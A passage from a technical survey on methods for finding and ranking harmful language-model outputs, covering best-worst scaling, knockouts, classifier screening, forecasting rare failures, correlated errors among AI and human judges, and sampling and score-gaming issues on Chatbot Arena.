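Rewarding the algorithm for finding the more harmful output corrects the direction of the search, but low regret is still the wrong goal. For bandits that observe rewards rather than comparisons, *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck and Munos, 2008) proves that reducing total regret raises the lower limit on simple regret, which is how far the finally recommended option falls short of the best. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*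 (2012) gives this limit as e^(−C × total regret), where C is a constant. If total regret grows with the logarithm of the number of trials, simple regret can't shrink faster than a power of that number, whereas a method built for identification can make it shrink exponentially. A bandit rewarded for finding harmful outputs would also be unsuitable for live users, since it would show them the most harmful outputs as often as possible.

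Any filter that selects good outputs can hide the bad ones. In one version of Ganguli's assistant, the model wrote 16 responses and workers saw only the two that the harmlessness model scored as least harmful. Workers found it hardest to get harmful responses from this version, but they never saw any harmful responses among the other 14.

### Best-worst scaling

In best-worst scaling, a judge sees several items, usually four, and names the best and the worst. If A is the most harmful of four outputs and D the least, then A is worse than B, C and D, and both B and C are worse than D. One answer orders five of the six pairs, all but B and C. An item's score is the share of its appearances in which judges named it best, minus the share in which they named it worst.

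When a judge picks the best and worst of four outputs, the answer gives the order of five pairs. These orders depend on one another, so they provide less information than five separate judgments. There are 12 possible answers, so each one provides at most 3.6 bits, compared with one bit for a choice between two outputs. The judge also has to read four outputs instead of two, which makes the maximum 0.9 bits per output read, compared with 0.5.

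Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale. Human judges assessed how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were, either by rating them or by choosing the most positive and most negative of four terms. To measure reliability, the researchers split each set of judgments in half and correlated the two rankings. With about 32,000 answers in each half, the correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30 percent as many answers.

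Needing fewer answers may not save time. If a choice among four terms takes more than 3.3 times as long as one rating, the total time is longer, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure the effort involved. Model outputs are also much longer than words and phrases.

*Ruddit* (Hada, Sudhir and colleagues, 2021) used the method on 6,000 Reddit comments. Paid workers picked the most and least offensive comments in sets of four, and each comment appeared in eight different sets. The 95,255 answers produced scores with a split-half correlation of 0.88. Hada and colleagues also expected comparisons to reduce desensitization. After reading several very offensive comments, a person may no longer call a milder one offensive, but can still tell which of two is worse.

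Ordinary best-worst scaling scores the whole pool, so it uses many answers on comments in the middle of the ranking. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) developed a version that collects best-worst choices repeatedly to produce a more robust ranking, but found it too expensive for large tasks. A knockout in groups of four, in which the worst of each group advances, needs fewer answers to find only the worst output.

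### One harmful output per 1,000

Suppose a model writes a harmful output once in every 1,000 attempts. The chance that a pool of n outputs contains at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

For a pool of 16, this is only 1.6 percent. Reaching 95 percent takes about 3,000 outputs, which contain three harmful ones on average. Without errors, the options for searching such a pool are:

| Method | Answers needed | Outputs read, counting repeats | Rounds | Result |
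|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label each output harmful or not | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1 | All harmful outputs |
| Knockout in pairs | 2,999 | 5,998 | 12 | One output |
| Knockout in fours | About 1,000 | About 4,000 | 6 | One output |

Choosing the worst of four outputs takes the fewest answers but requires more reading than labeling each output. Judges have to read every output at least once with either method, and after reading one they can usually say whether it is harmful. With labels, they can also find all the harmful outputs and measure how common they are, without waiting for earlier rounds to finish. Labeling is therefore a better choice than comparison when harmful outputs are rare and easy to recognize.

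Errors affect both approaches. If a judge picks the harmful output in 95 percent of pairs, a lone harmful output survives 12 rounds only 54 percent of the time. If judges wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless outputs, 3,000 labels produce about 30 false alarms along with the three real cases. But rechecking about 33 flagged outputs takes little work, and comparisons can then rank the confirmed cases by severity.

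The case for labels is weaker when people disagree about where harm begins. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people with a written rubric agreed on 182 of 183 yes-or-no labels for unsafe responses. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked parents whether responses to prompts about risks to children were acceptable, without giving them formal criteria. Two parents agreed on 78 percent of labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53.

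Parents still disagreed when they compared two responses and either chose the better one or called a tie. They gave different answers on 29 percent of 120 pairs, and chose opposite winners on 17.5 percent of the 120. The 29 percent isn't directly comparable with the earlier disagreement rate because the comparison had three possible answers, but the two rates give no sign that comparing was more reliable. A clearer rubric may help more than a different format.

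### When the worst output is acceptable

A knockout always returns an output, even if nothing in the pool is harmful. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, more than 98 percent of pools of 16 contain no harmful outputs. Bradley-Terry scores have the same limitation, because no particular score separates harmful outputs from harmless ones.

The simplest remedy is to check whether the output the knockout returns is acceptable. If it is, and the comparisons were accurate, every other output in the pool is acceptable too. If it isn't, the project can remove it and repeat the search until the worst remaining output is acceptable.

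Judges can also give both kinds of answer at once. The students in Atil and colleagues' study ranked harmful responses from 1 to 3 and gave 0 to any that weren't harmful. They found harm in 49 to 61 percent of responses, depending on the model, which ranks alone could not have shown. The ranks still have no fixed meaning, because a 1 is the least harmful response in a set rated 1, 2, 3 but the most harmful in a set rated 0, 0, 1. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), reviewers saw responses side by side but first rated the safety of each from 0 to 3.

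A third option is to add anchors, which are outputs the project has already judged acceptable or unacceptable. Suppose experts agree that one anchor is just barely unacceptable. If judges consistently find a new output more harmful than this anchor, the new output is unacceptable too. Anchors give judges a shared example to use in place of their personal standards, but they work best when the anchor and the new output involve similar kinds of harm. An anchor about weapons doesn't help much in judging a response that encourages self-harm.

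Developers who want to use a reward model's scores to block outputs also need a threshold. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses a training objective that combines comparisons with safe-or-unsafe labels, so that the model learns both to rank outputs and to separate safe ones from unsafe ones.

If comparisons are much cheaper than labels, a project can use a few labels to locate the line. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding Bandit Problem with Both Duels and Pulls*, propose an algorithm that repeats three steps:

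1. Compare each undecided output with random opponents, and rank the outputs by their shares of wins.
2. Label the output in the middle, then the middle of the half that must contain the line, and so on.
3. Classify the outputs that are clearly on one side of the line, and repeat with the rest using more comparisons.

Each search through a ranking of 3,000 outputs requires labeling only about 12 of them, although a borderline output may need several labels. But by the paper's formula, the first ranking alone takes more than 600,000 comparisons with a 5 percent chance of error. Making that many comparisons makes sense when a label requires an expensive laboratory test, one of the paper's examples, but not when a person can label an output in about the time a comparison takes.

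Being good at comparing outputs doesn't guarantee being good at scoring them, or vice versa. *RankJudge* (2026) ranked AI judges by how well they compared conversations and by how well they scored them, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.81. A project that relies on a threshold should therefore test its judges on absolute labels, even if they compare well.

### Letting a classifier choose what people see

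Reading 3,000 outputs to find three harmful ones is slow, so projects often use a classifier to narrow the search. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, wanted 50 clearly harmful outputs from each of eight models. They started with 122,512 outputs:

1. A classifier called WildGuard kept the 6,380 that it labeled as unsafe answers to the harmful request.
2. An AI judge compared random pairs from the same model and chose the more harmful output. Each output took part in at least 50 comparisons, which makes about 160,000 in total.
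3. People reviewed the 200 highest-ranked outputs for each model and kept 50.

The reviewers therefore had to read only about 1,600 outputs. Since only the top of each ranking mattered, an adaptive design could probably have used fewer AI comparisons.

This process suits a project that needs clear examples, but it can't show that the 400 chosen outputs were the worst, because nobody ranked the 116,132 that the classifier removed. In a human check, WildGuard was 92.6 percent accurate, but overall accuracy doesn't measure how many harmful outputs a classifier misses. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, a classifier that flags nothing is 99.9 percent accurate.

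Missed cases also tend to be alike. Hada and colleagues point out that selecting comments by keyword finds insults with swear words but misses sarcasm and offensive comparisons. AI judges can also be too lenient. The three that Atil and colleagues tested found fewer harmful outputs than the students did. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automatic methods for detecting harmful responses with human labels and concluded that the choice of method is an important source of variation in results.

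To find out what a classifier misses, people have to read some of the outputs it passed. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), people labeled 76 responses that an AI judge had called safe and 76 that it had called unsafe. A sample this small can reveal frequent mistakes but will usually miss rare ones. If one in 1,000 of the outputs that WildGuard removed was seriously harmful, there would be about 116 of them, but a random sample of 76 would have only a 7 percent chance of containing one. Raising that chance to 95 percent would again take about 3,000 labels.

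A project can divide its human judgments between outputs that a classifier flags and a random sample of the rest. Hada and colleagues chose their comments in a similar way, taking two thirds from searches for strongly negative or emotional words and one third at random.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

A model that answers billions of prompts will produce failures that don't appear in any affordable sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this risk from prompts that have not yet caused a failure. They measure the probability p that each prompt produces a harmful output, then convert it to a score:

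ψ = −log(−log p).

One method is to plot each of the ten highest scores in the sample against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. The points often fall close to a straight line, which can then be extended to larger numbers of prompts.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a harmful output, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would then have a chance of about 0.2 percent, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7 percent.

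The researchers tested this on prompts asking for instructions to make dangerous substances. Most tests needed no judge because they used the model's probability of writing a specific harmful text. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method relies on future prompts resembling those in the sample, and they may not if attackers adapt.

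Measuring p for harmful outputs in general, rather than for one specific text, normally requires many samples per prompt. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one takes about 30,000 samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number by sampling from an altered version of the model that is more willing to cause harm. They weight each harmful output by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the altered model. If 250 of 500 samples are harmful, and they were on average 5,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimated rate is 250 / 5,000 / 500, or one in 10,000.

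With AI judges, these estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times as many outputs. A set of 500 is also small enough for people to label. However, the method requires access to the model's weights, and the result applies only to the exact prompt. For one harmful question to the model Phi-4, the estimated rate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the most harmful of 25 rewordings.

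Forecasts can also fail badly when the sample lacks a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested Jones's method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring risk as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models.

They reproduced the problem in a game where users try to extract a secret password from a model. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts. A sample of 44 prompts contains no such attack about 87 percent of the time, so its highest scores are a poor guide to the risk from these attacks, while a set of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. To fix this, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model so that its highest risks follow the forecast line more closely. This reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold in the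 password game, and a gentler version reduced it 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts. But the training needs large sets of prompts that include the rare kinds, so it can't prepare a model for an attack that nobody has thought of.

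## Errors that judges share

A search for harmful outputs fails when every classifier and judge misses the same kind of harm. Comparisons can fail in the same way, and the guarantees for knockouts and active ranking don't cover this case because they assume independent noise.

### What 64 judgments are worth

Suppose K judges compare the same pair of outputs. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two judges, measured over many pairs. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. If one judgment has variance σ², the average of K independent judgments has variance σ²/K. When errors are correlated, the variance is larger:

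σ²/K × (1 + (K − 1)r).

The K judgments are therefore only as precise as

K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

independent ones. With 64 judgments and a correlation of 0.2, the denominator is 13.6, so the judgments are worth about 4.7 independent ones. As K grows, this effective number approaches 1/r, so no number of judgments is worth more than 5:

| Judgments | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
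| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 13 | 8.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 64 | 15.4 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Upper limit | 20 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The last column is closest to the earlier knockout tests, in which the same AI judges repeated each comparison at a low temperature.

The effective number measures how precisely the votes estimate an average, but it doesn't measure how often the majority is right. That depends on how the judges' accuracy varies from pair to pair. Suppose judges are right 70 percent of the time on average, and their accuracy on individual pairs follows a beta distribution that produces a correlation of 0.2. A majority of 13 is then right 79 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent if the judges' errors were independent. In the earlier knockout among 16 outputs, this would lower the chance of a correct final answer from 95 to 78 percent. Even with an unlimited number of judges,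 the majority would be right on only 82 percent of pairs, because most judges prefer the wrong output on the other 18 percent.

### How much AI judges have in common

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families as judges. On 1,000 comparisons with known answers from the benchmark RewardBench, their errors had an average correlation of 0.44, so the nine judges were worth about two independent ones. Their majority vote was right 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 95.5 percent for the best single judge and an expected 99.5 percent if the errors had been independent. On a different task, changing the temperature or the wording of the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

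More accurate judges can share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels of AI judges on the same 400 pairs from RewardBench's second version:

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
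| The same three plus three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All of the above | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as the Gemini models did among themselves. Small models made different errors but also more of them, so the panel with the highest effective number of judges was less accurate than the three strongest judges. On a second dataset, which covered safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

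Shared errors also distort significance tests. Ten judges who each compare the same 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but those votes are not 1,000 independent observations. On one category of prompts, Hossain and colleagues drew many such samples and tested whether one set of responses was better than another. The difference was significant in 79 percent of samples when the test treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52 percent when it counted each pair once. A project can avoid this problem at no cost by averaging the votes on each pair before running the test.

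People may share fewer errors than AI judges. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. But these labels described the logical relation between sentences, not preferences between outputs. Kohli also took the majority of 100 annotators as the correct answer, so any mistake that most people make counted as correct, and the true correlation could be higher.

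### Length, tone and position

Length is the best-documented influence. In the human preference data analyzed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. AI judges showed a stronger tendency in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), choosing the longer summary in about 74 percent of the pairs they decided, although the winners averaged only 13 or 14 more words. Neither result establishes a bias toward length itself, because a longer answer may also contain more useful information.

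Confident wording affects people too. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants relied too heavily on answers that expressed strong certainty, in every language tested. The experiment measured trust in answers rather than choices between them, but a judge who doesn't check the facts could easily make the same mistake when comparing two answers. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a way to isolate the effect by randomly assigning hedged, neutral or confident wording to explanations with and without errors, changing only marker words such as "might" and "definitely." A project could test its own judges this way.

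The recent measurements of how screen position affects judgments concern AI judges. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges saw each pair in both orders. They chose whichever response came first in 15.0 percent of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2 percent.

Position is the easiest of these influences to remove. Judges who all see the outputs in the same order share the same error, but randomizing the order for each judge turns that bias into independent noise, which more judgments can average out. Length and tone are part of the output itself, so they affect every comparison that includes it.

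Inconsistent human answers can also lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues examined two datasets of human feedback in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the removed annotators' errors had been scattered evenly around the other annotators' answers, the averages would have stayed about the same.

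Agreement between judges can't reveal such errors, because judges who share a bias agree with one another. A better check is to test judges on pairs where the stronger output is already known. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model to write legal documents at three levels of quality. Practicing attorneys who compared the documents matched the intended order about 67 percent of the time. A test like this can't detect a bias toward length if the better versions are also longer, because judges who simply prefer longer documents will choose correctly.

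### Thirty-six pairs from one ranking

Judgments can also share errors because the same person made them at the same moment. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI had human labelers rank between four and nine outputs at a time for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine outputs yields 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs.

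These pairs contain much less information than 36 separate judgments. Nine outputs have 362,880 possible orders, so one ranking provides at most 18.5 bits, while 36 yes-or-no answers could provide 36. If a labeler is impressed by a confident but false answer and ranks it first instead of last, that single mistake makes eight of the 36 pairs wrong. And because a ranking can't contain a cycle, the pairs always look consistent.

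OpenAI's researchers first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, but the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Each output appeared in up to eight pairs, so the model was updated on it up to eight times. They then kept all the pairs from one ranking together and used them in a single update, with the loss

−(1 / number of pairs) × Σ log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Here r is the reward model's score, σ converts a difference in scores into a Bradley-Terry win probability, and the sum runs over all pairs in the ranking. Dividing by the number of pairs gives a ranking of nine outputs (36 pairs) the same weight as a ranking of four (6 pairs). This stopped the overfitting and made the reward model more accurate on new data. It also saved computation, because the model processed each output only once.

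The change corrects the weight of each ranking but not the labeler's mistakes. Having several people rank the same outputs would reduce the effect of individual errors, but not of errors most people share. Anyone who calculates a margin of error from such data should also treat the whole ranking as one observation.

### When asking again gives the same answer

In the extreme case, a judge's answer to each pair never changes. Braverman and Mossel (2007) analyze this case in *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling*. They assume that each pair can be judged only once, that each answer is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ, and that errors on different pairs are independent.

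If repeating a comparison always gives the same answer, no method can reliably find the exact order of n outputs. Two neighbors in the true order both rank above the same outputs and below the same outputs, so only their direct comparison can show which is better, and that answer may be wrong. If repeated answers were independent, about log n repetitions of each comparison would be enough to find the exact order.

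An approximate order is still possible. Braverman and Mossel look for the order that contradicts the fewest answers and prove that, with high probability, it places each of the n outputs within a constant times log n places of its true position. The total displacement is proportional to n, so the average displacement stays below a fixed limit however large the pool is. About n × log n comparisons are enough.

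The proof counts the answers that each order contradicts. A wrong order can contradict as few answers as the true one only if at least half of the answers on which the two orders differ are wrong. If they differ on d pairs, the chance of this is at most e^(−2dγ²), which shrinks quickly as d grows.

Consider a single output, compared by judges who are right 70 percent of the time, and suppose all the others are in the correct order. For the output to land m places too high or too low, at least half of its comparisons with the m outputs in between must be wrong:

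| Places from the true position | Chance that at least half the answers are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 40 | 0.6% |

This is why comparing an output with 40 different opponents gives 40 separate chances to correct a mistake, while repeating one match 40 times only returns the same answer.

The same reasoning favors a round-robin over a knockout when answers are fixed. With 70 percent accuracy, the best of 16 outputs wins a knockout 24 percent of the time, however often the judges repeat each match. In a round-robin, the best output wins an average of 10.5 matches, the second-best 10.1 and the worst 4.5, with a standard deviation of just under 2. The results separate strong outputs from weak ones but not outputs of similar rank, so they are more useful for choosing a shortlist than for naming a winner.

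*An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm can improve on these limits by guaranteeing a maximum displacement below the order of log n or an average total displacement below the order of n. It also gives a fast algorithm that reaches both limits if fewer than a quarter of the answers are wrong. The 2018 version, *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors*, required an error rate below one sixteenth. The newer guarantee still doesn't cover judges who are right only 70 percent of the time. Braverman and Mossel's method does, but it takes too much computing time to be practical.

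Comparing an output with more opponents doesn't remove a bias that affects all of its matches. Suppose judges' preference for length adds half a point to a long output's score on the Bradley-Terry scale. It will beat equally good but shorter outputs 62 percent of the time, and a round-robin will measure that inflated win rate very precisely. Braverman and Mossel note that their proofs can allow for some dependence between errors, as long as each comparison remains more likely to be right than wrong whatever the results of the others. A bias strong enough to make judges prefer the worse output violates this condition.

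### Cycles among AI judges

Fixed errors can also produce cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens with two older AI judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. (This is a different group from the Xu and colleagues who combined comparisons with labels.) The judges compared answers from groups of three models to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models. They saw each pair in both orders, twice each. The table shows how often their preferences were inconsistent:

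| Three models, from best to worst | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Two large gaps | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large gap, then small gap | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small gap, then large gap | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Two small gaps | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Deciding three comparisons by coin toss would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much more consistent than that. Presentation order affected its preferences on more than 96 percent of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo did better, but it sometimes produced cycles even where order made no difference. Averaging its preferences over both orders produced 17 to 44 percent fewer cycles than assigning the order at random. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect of order but increased the number of cycles.

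After averaging over all the instructions, Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 models they ranked, but the win rates still didn't fit on a single scale. GPT-4-Turbo won half of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time, but it won 72 percent of their comparisons.

Small deviations like this matter because AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rates against one fixed baseline. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20 percent of the models held the same position in every resulting ranking. On average, two of these rankings agreed on the position of 61 percent of the models.

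A round-robin with a Bradley-Terry fit avoids dependence on a single baseline. Xu and colleagues compared both methods with the human ranking from the website Chatbot Arena, with and without a correction for answer length. Their Kendall correlations correspond to these numbers of reversed pairs, out of 190:

| Design | Reversed pairs, no length correction | Reversed pairs, with length correction |
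|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 35 | 17 |
| Round-robin | 30 | 13 |

The round-robin removed four or five reversals, while correcting for length removed 17 or 18. In this experiment, a bias that affected every match therefore mattered much more than the choice of design. Part of the benefit of correcting for length may arise because Xu and colleagues used, as their reference, a version of the human ranking that already adjusts for style.

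Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM) adds a new model to the ranking with fewer pairings than a round-robin. After each pairing, the algorithm updates the new model's Bradley-Terry score and chooses the next opponent near its estimated place, much like a binary search. Adding the twentieth model takes five pairings instead of 19, and adding all 20 one at a time would take about 69 instead of 190. In 2,000 trials for each pool size, with randomly chosen models, SWIM agreed with the human ranking almost as well as the round-robin did, and both agreed with it better than the fixed baseline did. These trials did not correct for length.

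### AI screening with human checks

More AI judgments can't remove a bias that the AI judges share, but a sample of human judgments can measure it. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, have a cheap judge assess every pair and a more expensive one check a chosen share. Their estimate of a model's win rate is the average over all pairs of

G + (H − G) × ξ/π.

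G is the cheap judge's answer (1 if the model wins, 0 if it loses), and H is the expensive judge's answer. The indicator ξ is 1 if the expensive judge checks the pair and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of a check.

Suppose an AI judge picks model A in 620 of 1,000 comparisons, and people check 100 of them at random. In that sample, the AI judge picked A 62 times, but the people picked it only 54 times. Each checked comparison represents ten, so the correction removes 80 wins and lowers A's estimated win rate from 62 to 54 percent.

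The estimate is unbiased no matter how the AI judge's errors are related, provided that every pair has some chance of being checked by a human. But it is unbiased only relative to the human checkers, so if they also favor long answers, the corrected win rate will include that preference. The method corrects an average over many pairs, not the verdict on any particular pair, so it is better for comparing two models than for finding the best output.

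The best share to check depends on the price of each judge and on how often they disagree. If all pairs have the same chance of a check, the optimal share is

√( (cost of G / cost of H) × D / (V − D) ),

where D is the average squared difference between the two judges' answers and V is the variance of the human answers. Suppose the true win rate is near 50 percent, so V is 0.25, and an AI judgment costs a hundredth of a human one. For an AI judge that gives a plain verdict, D is simply the rate of disagreement:

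| AI judge agrees with a person | Share to check | Cost compared with human judgments alone |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 29% |
| 90% | 8% | 50% |
| 85% | 12% | 70% |
| 80% | 20% | 88% |
| 75% or less | 100% | No saving |

Neither the automated grader for GDPval, at 66 percent agreement, nor another expert, at 71 percent, would help here if it gave only plain verdicts. A judge that reports well-calibrated probabilities helps a little. With an AI judge that is right 66 percent of the time and always reports that probability, the best plan is to check 30 percent of pairs, which saves only about 4 percent.

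Targeted checking concentrates human checks on the pairs where the AI judge is most likely to be wrong. The optimal probability of checking a pair is proportional to √u, where u is the judge's expected squared error on that pair, and people check every pair whose u is above a certain threshold. This beats random checking only if the error rate varies between pairs and the project can predict where it is high.

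In the example with 85 percent agreement, suppose half the pairs are easy and half are hard, and the AI judge is wrong on 2 percent of the easy pairs and 28 percent of the hard ones. People should then check about 4 percent of the easy pairs and 17 percent of the hard ones. This reduces the total cost to 54 percent of the cost of human judgments alone, compared with 70 percent for random checking.

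Shared biases make it harder to predict where errors will occur. An AI judge that confidently prefers long answers will report low uncertainty on the pairs where it is wrong. Checks that target uncertain pairs will rarely find those errors, and each one they find will carry a large weight. This makes the estimate less precise, though it remains unbiased.

Angelopoulos and colleagues report their largest savings in a test without human judges. They estimated GPT-4's win rate against Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena prompts, with a small Gemma model as the cheap judge and the majority of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash judgments as the expensive one. Using settings learned from comparisons between other models, targeted checking reached a typical error of 5 percentage points with about 40 percent of the usual budget.

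Another test used human labels of whether an answer was correct and supported by its source. The researchers first collected 200 labels to choose the settings. Both random and targeted checking then saved money, but targeting was only slightly better because the cheap judge's estimated uncertainty varied little between answers. On several datasets, targeting based on the judge's actual errors would have done much better, so the main obstacle is predicting those errors. Random checking doesn't need such predictions, and it beat using the expensive judge alone in every experiment.

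## Chatbot Arena, unequal sampling and dishonest votes

Human checks can correct an AI judge only if the people checking answer honestly. A project can choose the judges it hires, but a public website accepts judgments from anyone.

The best-known site of this kind began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It ranks whole language models. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the first 240,000 votes, from about 90,000 people. Graduate students who judged a sample of the same comparisons and checked the facts agreed with the visitors 73 to 83 percent of the time and with one another 79 to 90 percent of the time.

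The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. It sells evaluations to AI developers and other companies, and investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026).

Leaderboard ranks can depend on tiny differences in score. In IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) for the week of November 16 to 22, the models ranked seventh to tenth are within two Elo points of one another. A model with a two-point lead wins 50.3 percent of direct comparisons, and it takes about 120,000 votes on the pair to distinguish that rate from 50 percent.

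### Which two models answer

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues published an adaptive rule for choosing the two models. It shows each pair with a probability proportional to

σ/√n − σ/√(n + 1).

Here n is the number of votes on the pair so far, and σ measures how much those votes vary. Since σ/√n is the standard error of the pair's win rate, the formula gives the amount by which one more vote would reduce that error. In the paper, σ also reflects how often the site shows the pair. The example below leaves this out and uses σ = √(p(1 − p)), where p is the win rate:

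| Pair | Votes so far | Win rate | Reduction from one more vote | Chance of appearing next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50% | 0.00025 | 58% |
| B | 100 | 90% | 0.00015 | 35% |
| C | 400 | 50% | 0.00003 | 7% |

The rule mainly favors pairs with few votes, such as those that include a new model, whereas Swiss pairing favors close matches. A pair with four times as many votes is about an eighth as likely to appear, while a pair with a win rate of 90 percent instead of 50 is only 40 percent less likely to appear.

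To correct for unequal sampling, the Bradley-Terry fit gives less weight to votes on pairs that appear often. If one pair is four times as likely to appear as another, each of its votes counts a quarter as much.

Chiang and colleagues tested the rule on votes simulated from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to 213,576 real votes. To measure win rates to a chosen precision, the rule needed 4,400 votes, 35 percent fewer than the 6,800 needed with random pairing. To measure the models' scores, which determine the ranking, it needed 16,400 votes, only 5 percent fewer than the 17,200 with random pairing.

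### What The Leaderboard Illusion found

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million comparisons on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models. They disclose that many of them work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues measured each model's share of each day's comparisons. Between January and March 2025, the highest daily share for a single model was 34 percent at both Google and OpenAI, 22 percent at xAI, 18 percent at Meta and 3.3 percent at the startup Reka. They conclude that the site did not appear to be using the published rule.

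A high peak is weak evidence on its own, because the published rule would also sample new models often. The rates came from only about 5,800 comparisons, so the highest daily rates probably overstate the true ones. But a tenfold difference is too large to be mostly chance, and under the published rule, new models from small developers should have had high peaks too.

LMArena, which runs the site, described a different policy in a post marking the site's second anniversary. It said it shows new models more often to reduce the uncertainty in their scores quickly, but shows the best models more often to please visitors.

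Unequal sampling affects precision even if the weights remove bias. A model that appears ten times as often as another gets ten times as many votes, so the standard error of its score is about a third as large.

Unequal sampling also affects access to training data, because developers can collect the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 percent of the Arena data and OpenAI 20.4 percent. They also trained a small model on two data mixtures, one with no Arena data and one with 70 percent. With the Arena data, the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts and scored by an AI judge. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 66.5 to 65.9 percent.

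### Private variants and retired models

Some developers tested several unreleased variants of a model on the site and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Picking the highest of several noisy scores makes the published score too high on average.

The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 points from testing 20. Arena replied that its analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as new votes arrive. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, argues that the spread of scores assumed in the simulation determined its result.

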